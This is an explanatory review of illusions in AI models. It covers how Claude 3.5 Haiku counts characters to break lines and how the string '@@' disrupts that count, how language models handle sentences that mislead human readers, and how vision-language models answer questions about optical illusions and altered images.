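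Copying could still be the mechanism, because it can itself approximate Bayesian inference. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) studied transformers that predicted sequences in which each symbol depended on the few before it. Their attention heads attended to earlier places where similar symbols had occurred and copied what came next, giving closer matches more weight. Attention to the token that marks the start of the sequence worked like a prior by adding the same small count to every possible next symbol. On tasks where adding such counts is the best strategy, the trained transformers came close to the Bayesian optimum.

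## Can an illusion be built from a known mechanism inside a model?

Most illusions that researchers try on language models come from the study of human perception. A researcher who already knows how a model computes something can instead build an illusion from that knowledge, by finding a cue the computation relies on and putting it where it doesn't belong. The clearest case is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), in which Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic worked out how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model predicts the end of a line of text, then used that account to find a two-character string that disrupts the prediction.

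### The line-breaking task

Much of the text that language models learn from, including source code, email archives, scanned articles and court rulings, has a fixed maximum line width. To predict the next token in such text, a model must predict when a line will end with a newline token. A person writing on paper can see the edge of the page, but the model receives only a list of numbers that identify tokens, which doesn't include the length of each token or the position of the margin.

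In the paper's main example, the last line of a passage is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The intended limit is 50, so eight characters remain. The next word, "aluminum", takes ten with the space before it and the full stop after it, so the correct prediction is a newline. In a matching passage about element 50, the next word is "tin", which fits.

The passage never states the limit, so the model has to infer it from the earlier lines. The first line has 49 characters, and adding the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53. The limit could therefore be anything from 49 to 52, and "aluminum." would fit only if the limit were 52. Haiku gave the newline a probability of 0.79.

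For their other measurements, the researchers removed the newlines from varied prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line.

### From token lengths to a newline

The researchers first looked for features, which are directions in a model's activations. A second network finds these directions by learning to rebuild the activations from only a few of them at a time. The researchers traced which features influenced the newline in the aluminum passage to get an outline of the computation, then studied the attention heads that carry out each step.

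Haiku first counts the characters in the current line. Its initial vector for each token contains information about the token's length, and five heads in the first layer combine these lengths into a rough total. Each head attends to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line, then shifts its attention to recent tokens. One head, for example, attends to the newline for about four tokens and then spreads its attention over the last four to eight. The amount of attention still on the newline therefore indicates roughly how many tokens are in the line so far. The head converts this to characters at about four per token, and adjusts the result if the tokens it attends to are unusually long or short.

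Each head covers only part of the range, but the sum of their outputs predicts the character count with an R² of .93. Adding heads from the second layer raises this to .97. In an archival version of the paper, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) explain that they left out the feed-forward blocks because attention heads affected the count four times as much. In this account, the model counts from the previous newline, and the illusion relies on this.

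After two layers, a linear probe can read the count almost perfectly, with an R² of .985. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of the variation among them. Ten features cover this curve, each responding to a range of counts. At the word "called" in the example, one active feature responds to counts of about 35 to 55 and another to about 45 to 65. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strength gives a more precise position.

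The next step is to compare the count with the line width, and here the curve is useful. An attention head compares two positions by taking the dot product of two vectors. If the count i and the width k were each a single number, the dot product would be i × k, which just keeps growing as the line gets longer and has no peak near the margin. Suppose instead that each is an angle on a circle, with θ degrees per character. The dot product is then

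cos((i − k)θ)

which is highest when the count equals the width. A head can also rotate the count by a fixed offset of ε characters before comparing:

cos((i + ε − k)θ)

The match peaks ε characters before the end of the line. With 2 degrees per character, an offset ε of 8 and a line width of 50, the match is perfect at 42 characters. It is still 0.72 at 20 characters, so a single circle gives an imprecise comparison. The extra dimensions of Haiku's curve make neighbouring counts easier to tell apart.

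Haiku has several heads that perform such a rotation, which the researchers call boundary heads. These heads get the line width from earlier newline tokens, whose activations contain the length of the line they end. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about .25. After a boundary head's weights transform them, the similarity reaches almost 1 where the width is slightly larger than the count. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. Because this gap between width and count is fixed, the same head can detect an approaching margin at any line width.

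A single boundary head's output can be nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku uses sets of about three heads, each with a different offset, and their combined output distinguishes the two cases.

The last step is to check whether the next word fits. Late in the model, the space remaining and the length of the next token vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary identified where a newline was needed with an AUC of .91. In the aluminum passage, the feature that most influenced the prediction responds when the next word would overrun the line. Its two main inputs were a feature for the approaching margin and one for the word "aluminum".

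### Removing and replacing the count

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, the researchers first removed it by setting the activations in its subspace to zero at one early layer. Haiku's predictions became much worse when the next token was a newline, but not when it was anything else. As a control, the researchers removed a random subspace of the same size.

They also replaced the count at the end of the aluminum passage by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for another count, in three neighbouring early layers. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change the line-break prediction. The same method worked on the two dimensions that represent the space remaining.

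Replacing the count is a stronger test than removing it, because replacement shows that a particular value has a particular effect, while removal shows only that the model depends on something in the subspace. But both tests force activations into a state that ordinary text might never produce. They also start from a finished count, so they reveal little about what determines where the model starts counting.

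### The "@@" illusion

To find an illusion, Gurnee and colleagues looked at what the important counting heads do in other kinds of text. In git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a program, some heads that normally attend from a newline back to the previous newline sometimes attended to the string "@@" instead. A line in a diff can begin with line numbers between two "@@" markers, followed by a piece of code, so it can make sense to start counting after the marker instead of at the newline. If that is why the heads attend to "@@", the string might also affect the count in ordinary prose, where it has no such meaning.

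The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum passage without changing the line lengths. The heads now attended to "@@" as well as to the previous newline, and Haiku no longer reliably predicted a newline, even though "aluminum" still did not fit on the line.

Any odd string might confuse a model, so the researchers tried 180 two-character strings in the same two positions. Half of them repeated one character, which made no clear difference. Most of the 180 lowered the probability of a newline moderately but left it as the top prediction. A few had a much larger effect, including "@@", double backticks, "&gt;&gt;", "}}" and "||". Most of these occur in code or separate one piece of text from another. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to disrupt the newline prediction more.

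In another test, Haiku had to choose the shorter of two lines, one of which contained "@@". When the text after "@@" was longer than the other line, Haiku chose the other line, regardless of the order of the options. This suggests that Haiku measured the marked line from "@@" onwards.

Such a comparison could yield a point of subjective equality. Suppose a line has 40 characters and "@@" ends at the fifteenth. If the count restarts completely, Haiku should judge the line to be as long as a plain one of 25 characters. If the marker only weakens the count, the point of equality should fall between 25 and 40. Moving "@@" along the line in small steps would show whether the error grows as the mechanism predicts. Gurnee and colleagues report the direction of the effect but not how the error varies with the marker's position.

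### What the illusion adds

The illusion supports the account in a way that ablation cannot, because the researchers changed only the text and the model computed every activation from that input. The illusion also tests an early part of the mechanism, the use of a marker as the starting point for a count. It was also a new prediction, since someone who knew only that Haiku was good at breaking lines would have had no reason to try "@@".

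The prediction, though, was only that "@@" should disturb the newline, not by how much or through which mechanism. The published attention pattern shows a head attending back from a newline, where the model computes the width of the line that has just ended. If "@@" made that line seem slightly shorter, the margin would seem closer and a newline should become more likely. A much shorter estimate could have the opposite effect, because the boundary heads respond only when the count is close to the width. Restarting the count on the current line would also make a newline less likely, because the line would seem emptier. Probing the count and the width after inserting "@@" could distinguish these possibilities, but the paper reports no such measurement.

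Another explanation is that "@@" makes the model predict code, which follows different rules about where lines end. Haiku might then count correctly and still give the newline a lower probability. The 180 strings do not exclude this, since most of the disruptive ones come from code. The correlation with attention does not exclude it either, because a cue for code could change both the attention and the prediction. The explicit comparison is better evidence for a miscount, since the question there is about length. A direct test would leave "@@" in the passage but restore the heads' original attention pattern. If the newline prediction recovered, the shift in attention must have caused the disruption.

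The evidence also covers very few passages. Gurnee and colleagues inserted all 180 strings at the same two positions in a single text, the aluminum passage. They do not report how often "@@" disrupts line breaks across a larger set of documents, and they tested only Haiku.

A more basic objection is that Haiku is counting rather than seeing. The paper describes the early layers as perceiving the text, but the model has no image of the page and adds up token lengths it learned in training. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of a line change how long it looks, even though the whole line is in view. Haiku's error is more like that of someone counting fence posts who gets distracted and resumes from the wrong post. It can still qualify as an illusion in the psychophysical sense if Haiku does misjudge the length.

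Gurnee and colleagues say they are "not claiming any direct analogy" with human visual illusions, though they find the parallels suggestive. They interpret both effects as a learned expectation applied in the wrong place. People use perspective to judge size, which can mislead them in a flat drawing. Similarly, Haiku may use "@@" as a cue for where a line starts, which leads to errors when "@@" appears in prose.

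### Place cells and boundary cells

The researchers separately compare Haiku's features with neurons in the brains of mice. The count features resemble place cells, which each fire when the animal is in a particular place. The features for the space remaining resemble boundary cells, which fire at a particular distance from a wall. In both the model and the brain, overlapping detectors cover a continuous quantity. Haiku's count features also respond to wider ranges at higher counts, much as the brain represents larger numbers more coarsely.

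This similarity can arise without a shared mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, with each point attracted to its neighbours in the sequence and repelled by the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve like the one in Haiku. Any system that has to keep many ordered values distinct in a few dimensions might arrive at a similar arrangement.

The resemblance to place cells could also come partly from the method used to find the features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds? (2026)* examined features that this kind of method learned from Llama-3.1-8B and found that they generally divide curved representations into overlapping local ranges. Gurnee and colleagues found similar ranges when they learned larger or smaller sets of features, but that shows only that the method gives consistent results.

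Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, gave Google's Gemma 3 4B passages of *Pride and Prejudice* wrapped at widths of 30 to 80 characters. Of the eight cleanest count features in layer 20, seven each matched a single neuron that responded most at the same position in the line. Some of the model's own neurons therefore respond to particular positions, but the researchers selected features with clear peaks, so these eight may not be typical.

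### The counting curve in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic have looked for the same mechanism in open models. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) tested several model families on 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. GPT-2 models predicted only 12 to 20 percent of the newlines correctly. Gemma-2-9B got 78 percent right, and Pythia-410m got 64 percent, even though it is smaller than the largest GPT-2. The researchers suggest that the models' training text matters more than their size.

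They also trained linear probes to read the character count at each layer. The last column of the table shows what share of the variation among the average activations is captured by three dimensions.

| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Share in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | .87 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | .85 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | .79 | 97% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | .72 | 97% |
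| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | .49 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | .36 | 79% |

The stronger models had smooth, ordered curves like Haiku's. Unlike in Haiku, the count was never clearest in the first two layers, and three dimensions were usually enough to describe the curve, rather than six. Some of this may come from the experiment, because Sinii and Balagansky's group, the T-Tech team, used only one line width, whereas Anthropic used many. If every line is 150 characters wide, the space remaining is always 150 minus the count, so a probe trained on one can read the other just as well. Where the count seems clearest in a late layer, the probe might therefore be reading the distance to the margin instead. The study also did not change any activations, so it cannot show that the models use these curves.

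In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened in Llama-3.1-8B. For lines of width 150, removing the three main dimensions of the curve at layer 5 raised the average distance between the model's first predicted newline and the correct position from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing three random dimensions had no effect. This agrees with Anthropic's ablation.

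Their other results make the shape of the curve harder to interpret. The researchers used probes to define an idealized helix, and removing it had little effect at the widths they had used to fit it. They then trained the model to bring its activations closer to the helix, without telling it where the newlines belonged. Across all widths, the average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. But when they copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. The training must have helped mostly by changing activations outside the helix's three dimensions, so the helix does not fully describe what the model uses to count.

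In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski saw a smooth spiral only around layers 18 to 22 of 34, which they contrasted with Haiku. But the count subspace had a stronger causal effect in layers 0 to 5, where positions were not clearly separated. As with Cacioli's findings on number size in Llama, the layer with the clearest curve may not be the best place to look for the computation.

The comparison step also seems to exist outside Haiku. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a set number of words. They found three heads whose combined output grew as the end of the sentence approached. Each head peaked at a different stage, much like Haiku's boundary heads. Two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study, so this is not a fully independent replication.

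The same heads also work when the prompt only implies a length. If a prompt contains two random strings of equal length between backticks, the model predicts that a third string will have that length too. When the researchers replaced the activations at the closing backticks of the first two strings with those from a prompt with shorter strings, the model predicted a shorter third string. The heads represented the target length and the current position on similar curves. In two of the three heads, the curves aligned best when the position equalled the target.

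These results may explain why other strings also disrupt Haiku. Backticks and vertical bars often mark the edges of code snippets and table cells, where a model may need to start a new count. The "@@" illusion could then be one case of a general tendency to count from separators. None of these open-model studies reports trying "@@", but researchers with access to the weights could test both the illusion and the effect of restoring the original attention pattern.

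## Do sentences that mislead human readers mislead models?

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have found other illusions besides the "@@" one, which Anthropic's researchers found by studying a model. These language illusions are sentences that readers systematically misinterpret or wrongly accept. They are easier to test on models than optical illusions are, because a model can receive the same sentence as a person, but it is harder to decide what the model's response means.

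### Three language illusions

Most people accept "More people have been to Russia than I have" at first sight. "More people" calls for a comparison between two numbers of people, but "than I have" supplies no second number. The problem is obvious in the full form, "More people have been to Russia than I have been to Russia". This is the comparative illusion. In an experiment with 494 people, Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025), in *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, found that readers rate such sentences about as highly as sensible ones. They explain the illusion as a rational repair. The reader assumes that the sentence may contain a slip and infers what the writer meant:

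p(intended | perceived) ∝ p(intended) × p(perceived | intended)

An interpretation is likely if people often want to express it and a small slip would turn its wording into the sentence on the page. "People have been to Russia more than I have" meets both conditions, and readers in earlier work chose it most often.

The depth-charge illusion is stronger. Readers take "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" to mean that nobody should ignore a head injury, but it literally means the opposite, that people can ignore every head injury, however trivial. A box that is too heavy to lift is so heavy that nobody can lift it, so an injury "too trivial to be ignored" would be so trivial that nobody could ignore it. This is odd, because triviality is a reason to ignore something. The full sentence means that no such injury exists, so people can ignore any head injury. The same structure is easier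 to understand in "No head injury is too trivial to be treated," which means that doctors can treat them all.

The third illusion involves words such as "ever" and "any", which linguists call negative polarity items. They need a suitable context, such as a negation that applies to their clause. "No authors that the critics recommended have ever received acknowledgment" is grammatical. "The authors that no critics recommended have ever received acknowledgment" is not, because "no" applies only to the critics. Yet people who must answer quickly rate this second sentence as more acceptable than the same sentence without a negation.

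The negative polarity illusion usually disappears when readers have unlimited time. In *Noisy memory encoding explains negative polarity illusions*, Zhang and Gibson (2026) brought it back by changing two words. Even with no time limit, readers were misled by "Many authors that few critics recommended have ever received acknowledgment". Zhang and Gibson suggest that people confuse similar words in memory, so readers may swap "many" and "few", which would make the sentence grammatical. The illusion tended to be stronger when the two words were more alike, but the study had only seven word pairs, too few to test this formally.

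### Surprisal as a response

A model that only predicts text cannot rate a sentence, so experimenters usually measure surprisal, which is low when a word is predictable:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. A sentence's perplexity is 2 raised to the power of its average surprisal per word. If the words in a four-word sentence have surprisals of 2, 4, 3 and 7 bits, the average is 4 bits and the perplexity is 16.

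*Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (Zhang, Gibson and Davis, 2023) applied both measures to BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Unlike the GPT models, BERT and RoBERTa fill in missing words using the text on both sides. For each illusion, the paper used 32 sets of three sentences, each containing an acceptable sentence ("Some head injury is too severe to be ignored"), an unacceptable one ("Some head injury is too trivial to be ignored") and the illusion. A model showed the illusion if it scored the illusion sentence lower than the unacceptable one.

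| Illusion | Shown by perplexity | Shown by surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative | BERT, RoBERTa | None |
| Depth-charge | None | RoBERTa, GPT-3 |
| "Ever" | None | All four |

Zhang and colleagues tentatively concluded that syntactic illusions mislead models more easily than semantic ones. They based this on surprisal, but perplexity gives the opposite impression. Part of the discrepancy may arise because the illusion sentence has "no villager" where the unacceptable one has "the villager", and perplexity includes any surprise at that phrase as well as at "ever".

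Even on "ever", the models matched people only partly. "Didn't", "did not" and "never" inside the relative clause do not produce the illusion in people, but each produced it in some models. In these cases, the models may have relied on a cruder cue than people do, such as any negation earlier in the sentence.

### Three explanations and what they predict

The models in the 2023 tests differed in training data as well as size, so the results could not show how an illusion develops. In *What can LLMs tell us about the mechanisms behind polarity illusions*, Paape (2026) used the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text and have saved copies from different stages of training. He tested models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and no post-training, and compared three explanations of the illusions in humans.

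Under rational repair, readers apply the grammar correctly to a sentence they have silently corrected. Paape argues that a text-only predictor cannot reason about a writer's slips, so if it shows the illusion, the illusion does not require such reasoning. Under shallow processing, readers rely on shortcuts such as "there was a negation somewhere". Models that are small or early in training might do the same, while larger or further-trained ones learn the real rule. Under grammaticalization, which applies only to depth-charge sentences, "No X is too Y to Z" has become an idiom whose meaning people store whole. Because the idiom is rare, models should learn it late, and larger ones should learn it better.

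Paape also changed the measure, because the surprisal of a single word can mislead. Suppose "missed" rises from 1 to 2 percent after "No detail is too small to be", while "noticed" rises from 5 to 20 percent. The surprisal of "missed" has fallen, yet the model now favours the literal completion, "noticed", more strongly. Paape instead collected each model's 50 most likely three-token continuations, sorted them by meaning and compared the total probability of each group. He did this for 64 depth-charge openings, each in eight versions, and 72 openings for "ever", each in three versions.

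The "ever" illusion faded as models grew, and the largest model did not show it. The smallest model made an error not known in people. It produced more words like "ever" after a "no" in the relative clause than after a "no" that licensed them, presumably because the "no" in the relative clause was closer. The depth-charge illusion grew stronger with model size. Small models preferred literal completions such as "noticed", while larger ones moved towards "missed", which fits the illusory reading that people overwhelmingly choose. Even so, the 12-billion-parameter model's results remained between those for the two groups of control sentences.

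Paape concludes that rational repair isn't needed as the main explanation. He proposes that similar constructions interfere with each other and that shortcuts survive alongside learned rules. The two illusions change in opposite directions as models get larger, which fits an idiom account for one and a learnable rule for the other, but some of his results fit less well. Larger models also moved towards negative completions of "This detail is not too small to be", which is not the idiom and literally calls for "noticed". A general difficulty combining "not" or "no" with "too" could therefore explain both trends. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, which Paape followed through training, the "ever" illusion was absent after 10,000 steps and appeared later, so the model did not simply replace a shortcut with a rule.

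The argument against rational repair also depends on what that account claims. Zhang, Wang and Shain treat it as a description of which interpretations readers reach, without committing to conscious reasoning or any other mechanism. A model trained on text full of mistakes has to predict what follows them, so it could learn to discount them without any theory of the writer's mind. Even if Pythia produces the illusion in some other way, people may still experience it because they repair the sentence.

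### What a match or a mismatch means

When a model's surprisal shows an illusion, the safest conclusion is that statistics learned from text can produce the same preference that human readers show, even if the model has not misinterpreted the sentence. People write sentences like "No detail is too small to be ignored", so a model that interpreted the literal meaning perfectly should still predict "ignored". Its probabilities predict what people will write, so a common phrase will have low surprisal whether or not it makes sense.

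A model that does not show the illusion may not have understood the sentence either. Paape points out that a small model could predict "noticed" from "too small to be" alone, without using the "No" at the beginning. Zhang, Gibson and Davis found a similar problem in sentences with an extra "not". "No head injury is too trivial to not be ignored" makes sense when worked through, but the models preferred versions that did not make sense, so their resistance to the depth-charge illusion was poor evidence of literal comprehension.

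### Asking what the sentence means

A comprehension question tests interpretation more directly. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, asked people and 31 models questions such as "Can you ignore head injuries?" after a depth-charge sentence. The literal answer is yes. A plain control sentence, "Every head injury is severe enough to be ignored", has the same answer and is just as absurd. The control helps separate misreading from a refusal to endorse bad advice.

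The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column is for a different sentence structure. For example, for "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain", one question is whether the barber climbed the mountain, and the correct answer is no.

| | Depth-charge | Plain control | Banker and barber |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28 | not given | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 78 | 98 |
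| GPT-4.1 | 63 | 99 | 100 |
| o3, low reasoning effort | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 83 | 94 | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80 | 74 | 35 |

GPT-4o seems to be misled in much the same way as people. It usually accepted the conclusion after the absurd control sentence but rejected the same conclusion after the depth-charge sentence. GPT-5 mostly gave the literal answer, and more reasoning hardly changed its score (82 percent). These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would answer.

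Llama-3.2-1B scored almost as well as GPT-5, probably just because it favours "yes". It did well on questions whose answer was yes and badly on those whose answer was no. The pattern is even clearer in Qwen3-0.6B. When the researchers switched on its reasoning mode, its depth-charge score rose from 51 to 92 percent, while its score on the banker and barber questions fell from 52 to 6 percent. The depth-charge scores have the same problem as a hit rate reported without a false-alarm rate. Adding depth-charge questions whose literal answer is no, such as "Must you treat head injuries?", would solve it.

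Some of the gap between people and GPT-5 may come from memory and time pressure, although the depth-charge illusion also persists when people have time to think. The human participants saw each word for 400 milliseconds, could not look back, and had five seconds to answer, with late answers counted as wrong. The models had the whole sentence available.

Written reasoning is also evidence, but it is easy to misinterpret. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) compared the reasoning DeepSeek-R1 wrote for comparative illusions with its reasoning for matched sentences that made sense. On average, the model wrote over 1,000 more tokens for the illusions, which people also find harder to process. But it often wrote 1,000 tokens or more for the ordinary sentences too, sometimes repeating itself word for word. Long reasoning could even mean that the model had detected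 the problem rather than been misled. The study focused on the reasoning and not on the answers, so its results do not settle whether the illusions misled the model.

### Looking between the sentence and the answer

Activations could help distinguish a misreading from a familiar phrase. *When Context Misleads* makes the most detailed attempt so far, using a related illusion in Dutch. In one of its stories, Megan eats a yellow pear but does not eat a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. "Again" is wrong, but people read the sentence more easily than when the story has not mentioned an apple. All ten models tested, the largest with 9 billion parameters, likewise gave "apple" a lower surprisal after the earlier mention.

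Repetition could produce this effect, since models tend to give a word a higher probability once it has appeared in the prompt. But repetition doesn't explain why surprisal was even lower when Megan had eaten the apple and not the pear, because "apple" again appeared only once, and earlier in the prompt. The models therefore seem to have tracked what she ate, at least partly, while also being influenced by the irrelevant mention.

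To find the attention heads involved, the researchers then silenced 25 heads in a medium-sized Dutch GPT-2, choosing those whose spread of attention differed most between the illusion and the version with no earlier apple. Surprisal stayed the same in the version with no earlier apple and changed in the other three. Silencing the same heads had a similar effect in a second set of stories with two characters. The researchers interpret these heads as tracking coherence, both real and illusory. But heads that copy earlier words would produce the same pattern, because only the unaffected version had no earlier "apple" to copy. Removing "again" from the stories would be a useful control, since copying should continue without it.

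If models had a separate internal signal for ungrammatical sentences, an experimenter could check whether an illusion fails to trigger it. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) looked for features that respond to such violations. Removing these features made ungrammatical sentences more probable, but in most cases, including GPT-2's handling of words like "ever", it also affected grammatical ones. The models contained relevant information but no cleanly separate signal.

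Researchers can also track how a model's preference changes from layer to layer. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, converted the activations at each layer into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. They tested 18 base models on questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago for the capital of Illinois. On the questions about capitals, OLMo-2 13B typically favoured the wrong city in its middle layers and the right one at the end. GPT-2 favoured the wrong city throughout, while Llama-3.1 405B favoured the right one throughout.

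The same method could compare "ignored" with "noticed" after a depth-charge opening. If a model favoured "noticed" in its middle layers and "ignored" at the end, the literal completion would have been available before the familiar phrase replaced it. Even then, the early preference might come only from "too trivial to be", so the experimenter would also need to change "No" to "This" and find the layer at which the preferences for the two openings diverge.

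## What do optical illusions show about models that see images?

A language model processes a misleading sentence directly, but it receives a picture only after another network has turned the picture into vectors. An optical illusion could therefore arise in that network or in the language model, and researchers have to design experiments that distinguish the two possibilities.

### How a picture reaches the language model

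A typical vision-language model cuts the picture into a grid of small squares called patches. An image encoder turns each patch into a vector, which can also depend on the surrounding patches. A small network called the projector converts these vectors to the length the language model uses, and the language model processes them in one sequence with the words of the question. A 14-by-14 grid gives 196 vectors, which take up about as many positions in that sequence as a long paragraph.

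The encoder could cause an illusion if the surrounding parts of an image distort the vectors that represent a property such as length or brightness. The error should then appear in unfamiliar drawings and change with the inducers. Inducers are the parts of a figure that mislead people, such as the arrowheads in the Müller-Lyer illusion.

The language model could answer a question about an illusion from expectation alone. Articles about the Müller-Lyer figure state both that one line looks longer and that the two lines are equal. A model that recognises the figure can give either answer from memory, depending on the question, so even a correct answer doesn't show that it compared the lines.

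### The first benchmark

*Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first benchmark to test vision-language models on illusions. Its 100 pictures, adapted from 16 source images, each show two objects that look different to people but have identical pixels. In one task, the model had to say whether the objects were the same, both in the illusion and in a version without the misleading surroundings. Answering "different" for the illusion and "same" for the plain version counted as humanlike. In the other three tasks, the model had to choose the object that fitted a description, describe a specified object, or draw a box around a described one. Each picture in these tasks had a flipped partner with the opposite answer, so a model could not pass by always choosing the left side.

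The four model families tested, including LLaVA and InstructBLIP, often called the objects different even in the plain version, so those answers aren't evidence about illusions. According to Scientific American's *What Does an AI Do When It Sees an Optical Illusion?*, the models' answers matched human answers about 16 percent of the time on average. The highest match was 75 percent, for locating objects in perspective illusions. Larger models tended to match people more often, but the correlations were based on only four model sizes per family, and several were not statistically significant.

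The benchmark included colour constancy, the tendency to see an object's colour as stable when the light changes. A red ship under a blue filter and a blue ship under a red filter can have the same pixel colours, yet people still see one as red and the other as blue. Scientific American describes an informal test in which GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, said the sashimi in a new, blue-filtered photograph was pink. The model could not have memorised the photograph, but it could have answered "pink" because sashimi is often pink. An object with no usual colour, such as a painted block, would be a better test.

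### Pictures that only resemble illusions

In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) reversed the usual experiment by making look-alikes of ten famous illusions that contained no illusion. In one, the Müller-Lyer lines had plainly different lengths. In another, an ordinary duck replaced the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. He also used simpler control images to check whether a model could answer the question at all.

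A model can answer correctly about a real illusion by examining the image or by remembering the illusion, but relying on memory leads to the wrong answer for a look-alike. Ullman tested eight models in December 2024. The three strongest, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, recognised most of the illusions, but they also reported illusions in most of the look-alikes and some of the control images. The other five did poorly on all three sets, so their errors are harder to interpret.

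Starting the question with "In the following visual illusion" made the three strongest models call nearly every look-alike an illusion. This result is weaker evidence of recall, because that wording falsely labels the look-alike an illusion and the models may have relied on the label. Ten look-alikes are too few to rank the models, but they are enough to show that a model's human-like description of an illusion is poor evidence that the model sees it.

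### Familiar objects with the wrong number of parts

Familiar objects allow a larger test because most people already know facts about them, such as how many legs a dog has. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered images of animals, logos, flags, chess positions and game boards, usually by changing a single element, and asked models to count. They also included six optical illusions and a set of patterned grids in which one cell broke the pattern. Five models available in early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about a sample of unaltered images correctly. Across the seven tasks, they averaged 17.05 percent accuracy, and about three quarters of their answers matched the wrong answer the researchers expected.

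The average overstates how well the models counted, because it includes yes-or-no questions about illusions, on which they scored 51 percent. Without those questions, the average falls to about 11 percent. The 51 percent is also misleading, because it combines 78 percent on the original illusions with 24 percent on versions altered to reverse the answer.

Removing the background raised the overall average by 21.09 points, to 38.14 percent, which suggests that recognising the scene prompts the usual answer. Expectations can also come from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues invented the patterns in the grids, so no model could have learned them in training, yet 56 percent of the wrong answers followed the pattern of the surrounding cells.

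To find where the count was lost, Vo and colleagues trained linear probes on a LLaVA model with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model. A probe on the encoder's vectors distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95 percent accuracy, and one on the language model's last layer did so with 89 percent accuracy. The model's answers were right only half the time, because it answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal. They conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detects.

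The probe on the last layer was more accurate than the model's answers, which suggests that the model fails to use information it has encoded. However, an image generator had edited each five-legged picture to add the leg, so the probe may have relied partly on traces of the editing. Rectangles drawn by a program avoid this problem. A probe on the encoder distinguished four rectangles from five 99 percent of the time, but the model answered correctly only about 66 percent of the time. There is no reason to expect four rectangles rather than five, so some of the model's errors probably come from poor counting rather than expectation.

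Newer models still make these errors. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of normal and altered images and tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with written reasoning switched off. Average accuracy fell from 91.6 percent on normal images to 49.5 percent on altered ones, while people scored 97.5 percent on the altered ones. The models gave the usual count in 77 percent of their errors. These scores are not comparable with the 17 percent from 2025 because the images were different and each question offered four answers.

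Replacing a name such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question hardly changed the results, so the models must have recognised the subject from the picture. Alzahrani and colleagues then tried to weaken the effect of recognition. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and so did warning the model that counts might be unrealistic. Written reasoning added 3.8 points in the four models tested. Strengthening attention to the relevant parts added 3.3 points in the 14 open models, even using the best of 12 settings for each model. Blurring should have helped more if recognition were the only obstacle, although a leg or a feather may still reveal the animal.

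### Changing an illusion step by step

In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) altered 27 illusions at ten strengths, so that the parts to be compared really did differ. They also made versions of every picture without the inducers, the elements that cause the illusion. A model got credit only if it correctly answered both "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?", so it could not score by always saying "yes". The table gives the percentage correct for four of the 15 models, all from 2025.

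| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original, no inducers | Altered, no inducers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92 | 4 | 97 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68 | 28 | 89 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 | 51 | 84 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22 | 14 | 74 | 11 |

GPT-5, Opus and Haiku all average 48 percent on the two kinds of illusion but behave very differently. GPT-5 detected about half the real differences when the inducers were absent and almost none when they were present, whatever the strength of the alteration. Sun and colleagues attribute this to memory overriding vision, and a strong preference for the textbook answer "same" would explain it well.

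They describe Opus's results as competition between perception and memory. But the inducers lowered its accuracy by about 21 points whether the parts were equal or not. If Opus were recalling the answer "same", that should have helped when the parts were equal, so the pattern looks more like a loss of sensitivity than a bias towards one answer.
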